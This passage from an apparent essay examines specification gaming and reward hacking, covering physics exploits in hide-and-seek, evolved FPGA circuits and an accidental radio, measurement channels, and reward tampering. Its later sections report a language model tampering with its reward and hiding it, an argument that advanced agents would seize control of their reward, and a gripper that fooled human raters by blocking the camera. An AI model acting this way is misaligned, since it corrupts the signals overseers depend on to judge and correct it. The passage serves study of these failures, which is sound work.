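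The fullest example is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The agents were spheres in the MuJoCo physics engine, not models of any robot. Hiders scored a point when all of them were out of view and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers scored the reverse. Neither team earned points for using objects.

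After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before play began. Baker and colleagues expected progress to end there. But after 380 million games, seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and "surfing" it to the shelter. This worked because agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders responded by locking every box. They also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

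Both tricks look like cheating because they are physically absurd. Nobody can tow a platform while standing on it, and a solid ramp doesn't pass through a solid wall. Dharna and colleagues report that the designers wanted creative strategies that a human player might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics engine. OpenAI wrote in its post on the project that agents often exploit the environment or the physics engine "in an unintended way". Baker and colleagues list surfing among the "unwanted behaviors" they hope to prevent in future environments, but they also count it as one of the six strategies that show how far the agents progressed.

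So the designers applied a physical standard, at least in part, but it came from their research aims. Baker and colleagues wanted evidence that competition can produce "physically grounded and human-relevant behavior", and a trick that depends on an impossible force is poor evidence of that.

Physical possibility matches the designers' judgement about the ramps, but not about two other behaviours in the same game. According to Dharna and colleagues, the arena originally had no edge, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards behind it forever. People could do that in a large enough field, but the designers rejected it, enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it. An agent can also lock a box in place with a single action, and only its own team can release it. Ordinary boxes don't work like that, but the designers built the ability in and treated its use as a skill.

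In many games, physics doesn't determine what counts as cheating. A platform game may let a character jump a second time in mid-air, and a player who does so isn't breaking the rules. When researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the video game *StarCraft II*, the agents learned to run out of the area where the researchers' software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that this earned reward but was not what the researchers had in mind. They rejected it because they were testing whether their agents could fight, a reason unrelated to physics.

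A loophole can be acceptable, depending on what the task is for. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when researchers use Atari games only to test whether a learning algorithm can maximise a score, it doesn't matter whether the agent wins through a loophole.

A defender of reality could make the weaker claim that ordinary physics is the default. A designer who asks for walking, stacking or hiding is using words people learned in the physical world, and probably expects solid things to stay solid. That seems right, and it explains why the leg-hooking slide immediately looks wrong. But this default is a guess about what the designer wants, and a mid-air jump or a lockable box is enough to override it.

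### Experiments and simulations in philosophy

Philosophers of science have argued over the related question of whether an experiment on a physical system deserves more trust than a computer simulation. In both, researchers study one system, such as a laboratory sample or a running program, to learn about another, called the target.

Francesco Guala, in *Models, Simulations, and Experiments* (2002), argued that an experiment has an advantage over a simulation because the same kinds of causes operate in the laboratory and in the target, while a simulation resembles its target only in form, through equations that somebody wrote. Mary Morgan made a similar case in *Experiments versus Models* (2005), adding that an experiment can confound researchers with a result their theory cannot explain. A model can surprise them, but its behaviour still follows from what they put into it. Sagging battery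 voltage, which simulators rarely include, illustrates her point.

Wendy Parker disputed this in *Does Matter Really Matter?* (2009). She argued that a simulation study is itself an experiment on a material system, because researchers intervene on a programmed computer, which is a physical object, and watch what changes. To justify conclusions about the target, the computer and the target must be similar in the respects that bear on the question. Shared material is one way to get that similarity, and it can be the safest choice when little is known about the target, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. In Parker's example of weather forecasting, a tank of air and water has the same materials as the atmosphere, yet forecasters do much better with computer models, which capture the large-scale motions that matter for tomorrow's rain.

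Others moved the dispute away from materials. In *A Tale of Two Methods* (2009), Eric Winsberg argued that simulations and experiments differ in how researchers justify trusting them as stand-ins for the target. For a simulation, the justification rests on researchers' knowledge of how to build good models of the target, and whether it is weaker than the justification for an experiment depends on how good that knowledge is. Margaret Morrison, in *Models, Measurement and Computer Simulation* (2009), pointed out that measurement depends on models too. To measure gravity with a pendulum, a physicist must use theory to correct for air resistance and other effects, so the experimental result also relies on the kind of modelling that makes people distrust simulations.

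Sherrilyn Roush also defended experiment in *The Epistemic Superiority of Experiment to Simulation* (2018), but unlike Guala and Morgan, she did not attribute its advantage to shared material. She argued that, other things being equal, an experiment is better than a simulation when researchers don't yet know the answer to their question. Suppose engineers want to know whether a rubber foot slips on wet tile. Testing the foot on a real tile answers the question even if nobody knows the friction between the two, but a simulator can only return what follows from the friction value someone entered. Roush accepts that other things are seldom equal in practice, because an experiment may be too expensive, dangerous or slow.

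Roush's position and Parker's are more compatible than they look. Roush compares the two methods when both properly address the same question, and Parker asks how anyone knows that they do. If the engineers test the foot on a dry tile, the experiment reliably shows how the foot behaves on dry tile, which isn't what they wanted to know.

### The laboratory robot as a stand-in

That problem arises in every sim-to-real test, because the laboratory robot is a stand-in for the one the designers will deploy in a warehouse or a home, with different lighting, objects and wear. This would matter less if results agreed closely across laboratories.

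Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboColosseum* that agreement is hard to get because tasks that are the same on paper can differ in object placement, camera position, lighting and physical properties, so a difference in score may not come from the policy. In their main test, each comparison ran two anonymous systems back to back on the same robot and scene, and the scenes varied over 124 sites, including offices, homes and factories. In a separate test, each policy first trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task. The policies' rankings agreed only weakly between types of robot, at 0.24, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. GR00T N1.7 came first on one small arm, with 82.4% success, and third on a larger arm, with 42.4%. The tasks also differed between robots, so the hardware may not be the only cause.

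Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, tested two robots, Spot and Stretch, in laboratories in two countries. Each robot had to open the doors and drawers of an IKEA shelf whose layout a program chose at random. Depending on the subset of layouts, Spot opened between 65% and 100% of the drawers, and Stretch between 51.3% and 70.7%. Spot was better overall, but anyone who compared its worst subset with Stretch's best would have concluded the opposite.

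Gläßer and colleagues also work out why repeating a trial doesn't solve this. If a robot attempts each task J times in each of K random layouts, the variance of its average score is

(σ² + B/J) / K

where σ² is how much its true success rate varies between layouts and B is the chance variation within a layout. More attempts reduce only B/J. Suppose a robot succeeds half the time on average, and its true rate varies between layouts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If it makes 250 attempts at one task in a single layout, the typical error in its score is still about 20 points. Spreading the same attempts over ten layouts reduces it to about 7. A laboratory with one table is in the position of the single layout, however many times it repeats the trial.

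Repeated tests under one protocol can look reassuring. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports three rounds of physical tests on 18 tasks, in which overall scores barely changed, though small differences in placement and contact affected individual tasks. It is less clear how much the laboratory itself affects results. In the study by Gläßer and colleagues, each laboratory had its own robot, and one researcher assembled the matching shelf layouts in both. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) ran each task in only one test cell and leaves open whether another cell would give the same result. Some objects also wore down during testing, which may have changed the difficulty of the tasks.

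A physical trial's authority therefore has to be justified in the way Parker described. A simulator built from scans of a customer's kitchen may match that kitchen's layout and lighting more closely than a laboratory bench does, although a robot on the bench has real friction and motors. Which one better predicts how the policy will perform in the kitchen depends on what tends to make the policy fail, and paired trials can measure which predicts better.

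### Which claim the arguments support

The arguments for using reality as the standard mostly support the claim that a physical trial is the best guide to how a behaviour will perform, at least in similar conditions. Kadian's correlations, Morgan's confounding results and Roush's defence of experiment all concern what people can learn about a physical system. The separate claim that failures do more harm in reality doesn't depend on them.

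They give much less support to the claim that physical success or failure settles what the designer meant. By Roush's reasoning, an experiment has its advantage when the world contains the answer and the researchers don't already know it, as with the foot on the wet tile. If OpenAI had built a real arena with people, boxes and ramps, it would have learned that nobody can surf on a box, but not whether Baker and colleagues wanted the seekers to try, because a ramp and a box contain no information about that.

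## Physical quirks that optimizers have used

Most of the exploits described so far arose in simulators, so a tester could ask whether the behaviour would work on hardware. That test doesn't help when the training itself takes place on hardware. Since the 1990s, researchers in evolvable hardware have run evolutionary algorithms directly on electronic circuits. They load each candidate onto a real device, measure its output and breed from the best. Some of the resulting circuits depended on a physical quirk, a real feature of one chip or one room that the designers had not considered. An optimizer can exploit such a feature just as it would a collision bug in a simulator.

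### The tone discriminator

The best-known case comes from Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire by writing new settings into its memory. His model, the Xilinx XC6216, had 64 by 64 cells. Each cell exchanged signals with its four neighbours and computed a simple logical function of its inputs, such as AND. He used only a 10 by 10 corner, where 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, set all the functions and connections. No string of bits could damage the chip, so the evolutionary algorithm could try any of them.

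The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock or a few external components would have made it easy to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal in less than five nanoseconds, so a signal would pass through all 100 cells in under half a microsecond, while one cycle of the input lasts 100 microseconds at 10 kHz and 1,000 at 1 kHz. Thompson writes that many people thought the task impossible.

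The algorithm kept a population of 50 strings, which were random at the start. To score a string, a computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. A separate device, an integrator, added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was proportional to

|k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed strongly between the tones, whichever tone gave the higher voltage. The integrator's readings depended slightly on frequency, so without a correction, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a small score, and the population got stuck on such circuits. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which were almost equal, so that these "useless circuits" would score zero.

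The algorithm copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from higher-ranked parents, with 2.7 random changes per string on average. In the first generation, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one was mostly copying the input. Thompson wrote that later waveforms would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time. Rare stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and nothing visible changed after that until Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. The run took two to three weeks, at five seconds per test.

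### Unconnected cells that mattered

Thompson then worked out which cells the final circuit needed. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on any path to the output. He also ran a program that held one cell after another at a constant value and kept it there if the score did not fall. He could not hold the remaining thirty-two cells constant without harming the circuit.

Some of these 32 cells had no path to the output. One sent its result nowhere, yet the circuit worked much worse when Thompson held that result constant. These cells must have influenced their neighbours by some means other than the wires between cells. Thompson suggests the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), add that the circuit's timing relied on a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly parasitic capacitance, which is the unintended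 storage of charge between parts of a circuit.

Digital designers treat each cell as a logic gate whose output is either 0 or 1, and they avoid such effects by following rules that keep this description true. Physically, a gate is a group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output nearly always ends up at one extreme. The evolved circuit breaks these rules because it contains feedback loops that no clock controls and uses the gates as amplifiers whose voltages can vary continuously.

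This resembles the "failure of abstraction" that Krakovna and colleagues blamed for the leg-hooking robot. The evolved circuit depended on a difference between the FPGA's logic diagram and its silicon. But Thompson knew about this difference and wanted the algorithm to use it. His stated aim was to let it freely use "the genuine inherent physical behaviour of the silicon", instead of treating the chip as a fast way to run a designer's idealised model.

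### Temperature and position

The chip's case was at 31.2 °C, give or take 5 °C, during the run. At that temperature, Thompson tested the finished circuit with tones he had not used to evolve it. The output stayed at 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz, and pulsed between the two values for the frequencies in between. The circuit therefore had a good margin around both of the tones it was meant to separate.

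Temperature shifted these limits. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. The circuit has no clock, so it can only time a tone against the speed of its own components, which depends on temperature. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that the population had experienced during evolution, and Thompson thought that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

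Thompson also wondered whether the circuit would work on another chip of the same model, since no two chips have exactly the same delays. To investigate, he loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that was best in the original corner lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and after 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, the population recovered perfect performance. He then moved this population back to the original corner. The circuit that was best in the new region got worse, but another one worked perfectly.

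The 7% loss is a transfer gap in the same sense as a robot's. The training and reference environments are both physical, and they are two regions of the same chip.

Retellings make the circuit sound more fragile. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, says that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited the manufacturing peculiarities of one chip. The temperature claim is roughly right, although outside the 10 °C range the circuit made brief errors but kept working. The chip claim goes further than the 1997 paper, in which the circuit ran only on the chip where it evolved. Later tests found that it performed worse on a different chip.

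### One design on four chips

In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) measured how much chips of the same model differ, using a newer FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Xilinx had discontinued Thompson's chip, and manufacturers had stopped publishing what each configuration bit does, which held up this kind of research until outsiders decoded the iCE40's format.

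Before they evolved anything, Whitley and colleagues built an oscillator by hand, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. They linked the cells in the chip's central column into a chain, each feeding the next, and loaded the same design onto four chips at 20 °C.

| Chip | Frequency of the hand-made oscillator (MHz) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.503 |
| 2 | 9.912 |
| 3 | 9.538 |
| 4 | 9.365 |

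The fastest chip ran nearly 6% faster than the slowest. Whitley and colleagues call the test coarse, but no optimizer contributed to the design, so the differences come from the hardware. An algorithm could get a perfect score by evolving an oscillator that runs at exactly 9.503 MHz on chip 1, but the same design might run about 400 kHz too fast on chip 2.

Whitley and colleagues also evolved an oscillator on one chip. They scored each candidate by how close its pulse count over one second came to a target. When they loaded the best circuit onto other chips, two gave no output, and a third gave a stronger signal at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts, and the normal signal returned once the chip had cooled. After refrigeration to 7 °C, the output did not appear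 for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up.

These are single tests of one circuit, but they contrast sharply with the hand-made design, which ran on all four chips at slightly different speeds. The chips therefore differ only modestly when they run an ordinary design, and an evolved design can depend on the particular chip far more than the 6% spread suggests.

### The evolved radio

The other famous case, which Bird and Layzell describe, is an experiment by Paul Layzell. He had built an "evolvable motherboard", a grid of electronic switches that can connect plugged-in components in any pattern. He plugged in ten transistors, with the goal of producing a 25 kHz oscillator. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor, a component that stores charge, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, and Layzell wanted a circuit that needed none.

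The score for a circuit was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output signal, f its frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample, and k a scaling constant. The equipment took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds, so each test covered 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency. The last bracket is largest when the average frequency is exactly right, and the ratio before it penalises a signal that wanders. A signal that varies between 20 and 30 kHz and averages 25 kHz, for example, earns only two-thirds of the available points for frequency.

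The *a* term rewards a strong output even if it is only noise. Layzell included it because transistors are extremely unlikely to start oscillating by chance, and in his preliminary experiments the algorithm had needed an easier starting point. He also anticipated interference from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz. A circuit whose output was at or below 60 Hz earned only the *a* term, so mains hum could not count as an oscillation.

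Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with a signal of at least 100 millivolts. But on an oscilloscope, some high-scoring circuits gave a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency changed rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The radio signals seem to have been steady enough over 2 milliseconds for the circuits to score well. The metal tracks on the motherboard's circuit board served as an aerial.

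A radio receiver of this kind also needs an input that draws almost no current, and Bird and Layzell found signs of one. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and fell if that person was electrically grounded.

In their August 2026 retelling, Dharna and colleagues write that the algorithm produced a circuit with a "near-perfect" score. Bird and Layzell describe several such circuits and claim only "high fitness" for them. Dharna and colleagues also leave out the ten successful runs, which makes the radio look like the typical result.

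Even the working oscillators depended on their surroundings. Some worked until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. When Layzell loaded such a circuit again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if he set the switches in the original order, probably because that order left some charge on the board. In another of his experiments, a circuit worked only while his oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to earth through the instrument. Swapping the transistors for others of the same type changed an oscillator's frequency by up to 30%.

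### What separates the two circuits

The sim-to-real test does not distinguish the tone discriminator from the radio. Both earned their scores on physical hardware, so with the laboratory bench as the reference environment, each circuit has a transfer gap of zero. Layzell did compare a working oscillator with a simulation of it, but this was the reverse of a sim-to-real test. The simulated version failed to oscillate, even though it included all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuit. Nobody would call the real oscillator an exploit because its simulation failed.

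Trials in more places and on more chips may not be enough to keep reality as the standard, because both circuits pass on the original bench and do worse once conditions change enough. The radio would presumably fail in a room without computers, and the tone discriminator makes errors at 43.0 °C and loses 7% of its score when placed elsewhere on its own chip. Switching off only the nearby computers would separate the two circuits, but a tester would think of doing that only after working out where the radio got its signal.

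The strangeness of the method does not separate them either. The tone discriminator uses logic gates in a way their makers never intended, and it relies partly on cells that aren't connected to the output. Bird and Layzell welcomed this kind of freedom as much as Thompson did. They write that his evolved circuit used the silicon more efficiently than a conventional one, and they left their own algorithm just as unconstrained.

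The difference is whether the circuits did what the researchers wanted. Thompson wanted an output that stayed high for one tone and low for the other, and his circuit produced it. It also gave the right output for a wide range of other tones. Layzell wanted a steady 25 kHz signal, but the radio circuits gave a weak and erratic one. Bird and Layzell discovered this in the same laboratory where the circuits had scored well. They needed more detail about the output than the score gave them, but not a second environment.

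Thompson's experiment contains a smaller version of the same failure. Circuits that copied input to output scored above zero because of a physical property of the integrator used to measure them, so he adjusted the score to get rid of them. He welcomed quirks in the silicon that helped a circuit separate the tones, but rejected the integrator's quirk, which only made a circuit look as if it did.

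| Circuit | What it relied on | Did it do the task on the bench? | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator | One corner of one chip, at about 26 to 36 °C | Yes | A success that still needed to be made robust |
| Copy of the input | Small frequency effects in the integrator | No | "Useless" |
| Oscillator affected by the soldering iron | Electrical conditions while it was being loaded | Yes, until someone unplugged the iron | A working oscillator that generalised poorly |
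| Radio | Signals from nearby computers | No | Not an oscillator, but interesting as a sensor |

The evolved oscillator of Whitley and colleagues is harder to classify. Its output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and the equipment counted a pulse each time the voltage came back up. The frequency could be as much as 100 Hz off target. The score depended only on the number of pulses in a second, so uneven spacing did not affect it. Whitley and colleagues accept that the circuit "still completes the task", though an engineer who wanted a regular beat would probably be less willing to agree. They treat the instability as something to investigate, perhaps by testing for longer than a second.

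A correct output would not always be enough. If a computer near Layzell's bench had emitted a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal, a circuit that amplified it would have met the target on the oscilloscope. Layzell would probably still have rejected the circuit, because he wanted one that generates its own signal, and this one would lose its signal when somebody switched off the computer.

The same worry applies to the tone discriminator. Thompson didn't allow the circuit a clock, but his chip sat on a card inside a desktop computer, where it could have picked up a clock signal and used it to separate the tones. His temperature tests make this unlikely. The computer's clock would have kept nearly the same time while he heated the chip, so if the circuit had relied on it, the frequencies at which the output switched should have moved much less than they did.

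Bird and Layzell argue that the radio was only the second device ever to construct its own sensor, after an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask's device grew iron threads between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, and he rewarded useful growth with more current. In about half a day he trained it to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could produce a new sensor in this way, because the programmer has to decide in advance which signals can affect the circuit. Nobody had planned for the computers' radio signals to affect the circuit in Layzell's experiment.

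*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), a later account for artists by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, presents the radio as a model for interactive artworks. An artist making a sculpture that responds to visitors might want a circuit whose voltage rises when a hand comes near. Dharna and colleagues, who judge the same circuits as oscillators, describe them as "cheating". They agree with Bird and Layzell about the physics, including that the result could only have happened in a physical medium.

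The tone discriminator could also be unsuitable for a different purpose. Thompson suggested that such a circuit might decode data sent over a telephone line, but a telephone manufacturer would need thousands of copies that work on any chip and in a cold hallway, not a design tied to one corner of one chip. Thompson recognised this and planned to score future candidates on about ten chips at different temperatures. Using more chips would have done little to prevent the radio, since ten motherboards in a room full of computers could all have picked up the same signals. Layzell would have had to shield the bench or change what the score measured.

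## Measurement channels in the physical world

Thompson's integrator and Layzell's sampling equipment each gave credit to circuits that did not do their task. Each instrument was part of a measurement channel, meaning the sensors, software and people through which designers observe success and turn it into a score. Every system that learns from a score has such a channel, whether it trains in a simulator or on hardware.

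### From the state of the world to a score

Let s stand for the state of the world, such as the position of every object in a room. A sensor turns the state into a reading, o = h(s). A scoring rule turns the reading into a reward, r = f(o). The reward that drives learning is therefore

R(s) = f(h(s))

The designers care about the state, not the reading. R*(s) is the reward they would give if they could see the state directly and score it exactly as they intended. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses the same two symbols for the reward an agent observes and the reward its designers intend.

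An agent can exploit the channel whenever it can move the world from a state s₁ to a state s₂ in which

R*(s₂) = R*(s₁), but f(h(s₂)) > f(h(s₁))

Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that aims to minimise visible clutter and might hide things under tables. Suppose the designers want five toys in a toy box, and the robot loses a point for each toy its camera shows on the floor. If it pushes all five under the sofa, the reward rises from −5 to 0, but the box is still empty.

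Opryshko and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which a change of policy counts as reward hacking only if the total observed reward goes up while the total intended reward goes down. The robot would meet this condition if it used to put one toy in the box each day and now hid all five.

These formulas are the same whether or not s is simulated. On a robot, h is a real camera instead of a rendered image, and f is still a program or a person. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a real robot arm learns to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. It has one camera on its gripper, one in front and one at the side, and the reward marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Even with real physics, a person or program has to judge from observations whether the arm pressed the bell.

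Moving to hardware can make the channel longer. A simulator stores the position of every object, so a designer can compute the reward from s without a sensor, as Muratore and colleagues did when they compared simulators. The scoring rule can still be wrong without any sensor error, as when the Lego flip really did raise the bottom face of the red block.

### Reward tampering

So far the scoring rule f has stayed fixed while the agent changed what the sensor registered. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers usually assume an agent's actions can't affect the task specification. The assumption holds in a sealed simulator, where actions change only the simulated state and the agent cannot reach the reward function. It does not hold for an agent that acts in the world, because "any task specification has a physical manifestation". The reward function is stored on a computer, or the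 preferences are in somebody's head, so f is itself part of s and an agent may be able to change it.

Reward tampering means raising the reward by changing the objective's representation, or the process that computes the reward, instead of achieving the objective. The cleaning robot that hides the toys games this process without changing it. It would be tampering if it edited the program that counts the toys. Covering the camera lens is harder to classify, because the lens is part of the reward process but the scoring rule stays the same.

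People can be part of the process too. Krakovna and colleagues' imagined traffic system could earn a high reward by giving users useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The researchers see no clear distinction here between satisfying users' preferences and influencing those preferences. In their most extreme example, a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value.

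Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) uses a narrower definition, in which a model with access to its own code alters the training process to increase its reward. The researchers trained a language model on tasks that offered chances to cheat, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to a version of its own code, a situation it had never trained in. It tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to in 100,000 trials. Anthropic stresses that the set-up was artificial, because the earlier tasks deliberately rewarded dishonesty and the researchers told the model that it was in training.

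A sealed simulator protects the score from tampering better than a laboratory does. A policy trained in one has had no opportunity to tamper, so its successful transfer to a robot shows little about what would happen if it kept learning there. If it learned to tamper on the robot, its score would go up, and the tampering would look like success in a sim-to-real test that relied on the score.

### Whether the data can show what a reward stands for

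Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would have a reason to tamper even if its designers rewarded it correctly throughout training. They consider an idealised agent that must learn its goal from what it observes. Suppose its designers send a large reward whenever the world is in a state they like. The agent could conclude that the state satisfied them, or that sending the reward did.

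The agent has two hypotheses about its goal, R*(s) and f(h(s)). While the channel works properly, the two give the same values, so a year of correct rewards for tidied toys fits both equally well. The values differ only when something interferes with the channel, for example when a cover over the lens hides an untidy floor. Even then, the agent receives f(h(s)), as it always does, so the evidence can't count against the signal hypothesis, f(h(s)). As Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that". The ambiguity gives the agent an incentive to intervene in how it gets its reward, which some researchers call wireheading.

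The argument depends on six assumptions. One is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about how its environment works, including how rewards reach it, at least as well as people do. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, also lists a wide range of possible actions, which internet access might provide, and the ability to beat a weaker opponent in any winnable game. The opponents here would be people trying to keep control of the reward. The argument also assumes that the agent does not start out strongly inclined towards the world hypothesis and loses little by testing the signal hypothesis. A robot arm that has learned to press a bell meets few of these conditions.

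According to the University of Oxford, Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy. They also review ways to avoid the problem, including training agents to imitate people, and explain their concerns about each.

The best-known objection, from the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, is that reward changes an agent during training, but the agent need not come to pursue reward. One critic gave the example of a monk who can predict that a drug would feel better than meditation, but refuses it because he knows it would change what he cares about. An agent could likewise understand that covering the lens would get it more reward and still not want to do it. Cohen replied that the analysis applies to any agent that tries to maximise its reward, whatever its motive.

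This reply leaves open whether training produces agents that try to maximise reward, which is the real point of disagreement. The critics also accept part of the conclusion, but for a different reason. Pope thinks an AI would probably want to control its reward button so that further training couldn't change its values in ways it doesn't endorse.

Physical trials would not remove the ambiguity, because they give the agent more readings from the same channel, and those readings fit both hypotheses as well as the earlier ones did.

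### The gripper that blocked the camera

A much simpler agent has exploited a channel with a person in it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could easily write a reward function. A person watches two video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A program then fits a reward model, r̂, to these choices. It assumes that

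P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(total r̂ in clip 1) / [exp(total r̂ in clip 1) + exp(total r̂ in clip 2)]

If the predicted rewards r̂ total 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. The agent trains to maximise r̂ while the person compares new clips as its behaviour changes. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

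In this channel, a video records the state, people judge the video, and a model fitted to their judgements supplies the reward. OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the single viewpoint from which people watched the robot. The OpenAI team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

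The trick took place in a simulator but did not depend on one. No object passed through another, and the gripper used no impossible force. The trick needed only a flat image from one position, in which something close to the camera hides or overlaps something further away. A real camera produces the same kind of image, so a real arm could very probably learn the same trick. Shadows in real footage might give the gripper away, and a person standing next to the arm could walk around it, but neither would help much if the raters saw only short clips from a single fixed camera.

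If the team had moved the policy to a real arm and shown the raters clips from the same angle, the raters would probably have approved of it again. The transfer gap would then have been close to zero, even though the arm would have been holding nothing. This is an inference from how cameras work, since OpenAI did not describe a trial on hardware.

Some standard simulated tasks subtract points for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a person can't see torque in a video. A gait that strains the motors can look exactly like one that doesn't, and the same would be true in footage of a real robot.

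The other observation concerns the fitted model. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent this, because people could mark down behaviour that the model had wrongly rewarded. More comparisons alone would not have fixed the gripper, because each new clip came from the same camera and the people rating it would have made the same mistake.

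### Sensor faults built into a simulator

Opryshko and colleagues studied sensor errors known from real robots. An inertial sensor measures acceleration, which software can use to estimate a robot's speed. Hard footfalls can exceed the sensor's range and make the estimate too high, so a robot rewarded for speed would get more reward by stamping. An optical-flow sensor points a camera at the ground and estimates speed from the image's motion and the camera's height. Very close to the ground, errors in the motion and height measurements can combine to make the speed estimate too high.

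The researchers built these faults into two standard running tasks in the MuJoCo physics engine and added a reward button to a third task, in which an arm reaches for a target. The thresholds are in the simulator's units.

| Simulated robot | What the fault represents | When the extra reward arrives | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, with four legs | Inertial sensor overloaded by impacts | Contact force above 400 and forward speed above 3.5 | 10 times the contact force |
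| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Optical-flow sensor too close to the ground | Front tip below a height of −0.23 and forward speed above 6 | 1 point per millimetre below zero |
| Reacher, a jointed arm | A button that the arm can hold down | Tip stays in one small region for 15 steps | 50 points, once |

The performance measure, R*, left out the extra reward. Each agent first moved at random for a period, which was unlikely to set off any of the faults, and used that experience to build a model of what rewards to expect.

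The proposed safeguard acts when a new experience brings a reward that differs from the model's prediction. The program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores worse. This is meant to let the agent learn from ordinary surprises while rejecting those that would lead it towards behaviour its current estimates score poorly. These checks made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the three MuJoCo tasks.

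Opryshko and colleagues ran each task ten times. A standard learning algorithm found the faults and pursued the extra reward. The version with the safeguard performed about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on R* itself. On HalfCheetah its average was slightly lower, but within the margin of uncertainty. Exploiting the faults did not always help, even in training terms. The standard Ant agent sought high contact forces, and the researchers suspect this prevented it from learning a stable gait.

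The study also tested a much simpler method, which fixed the reward model after the random period and trained the agent on the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. This matched training on R* in five of the seven tasks, including all three in the table. Most of the protection against sensor faults therefore seems to have come from reward information the agent gathered before it encountered the fault, rather than from comparing two copies. However, the simpler method was somewhat less reliable. In one Ant run, the agent exploited errors in the fixed model, and its predicted score rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

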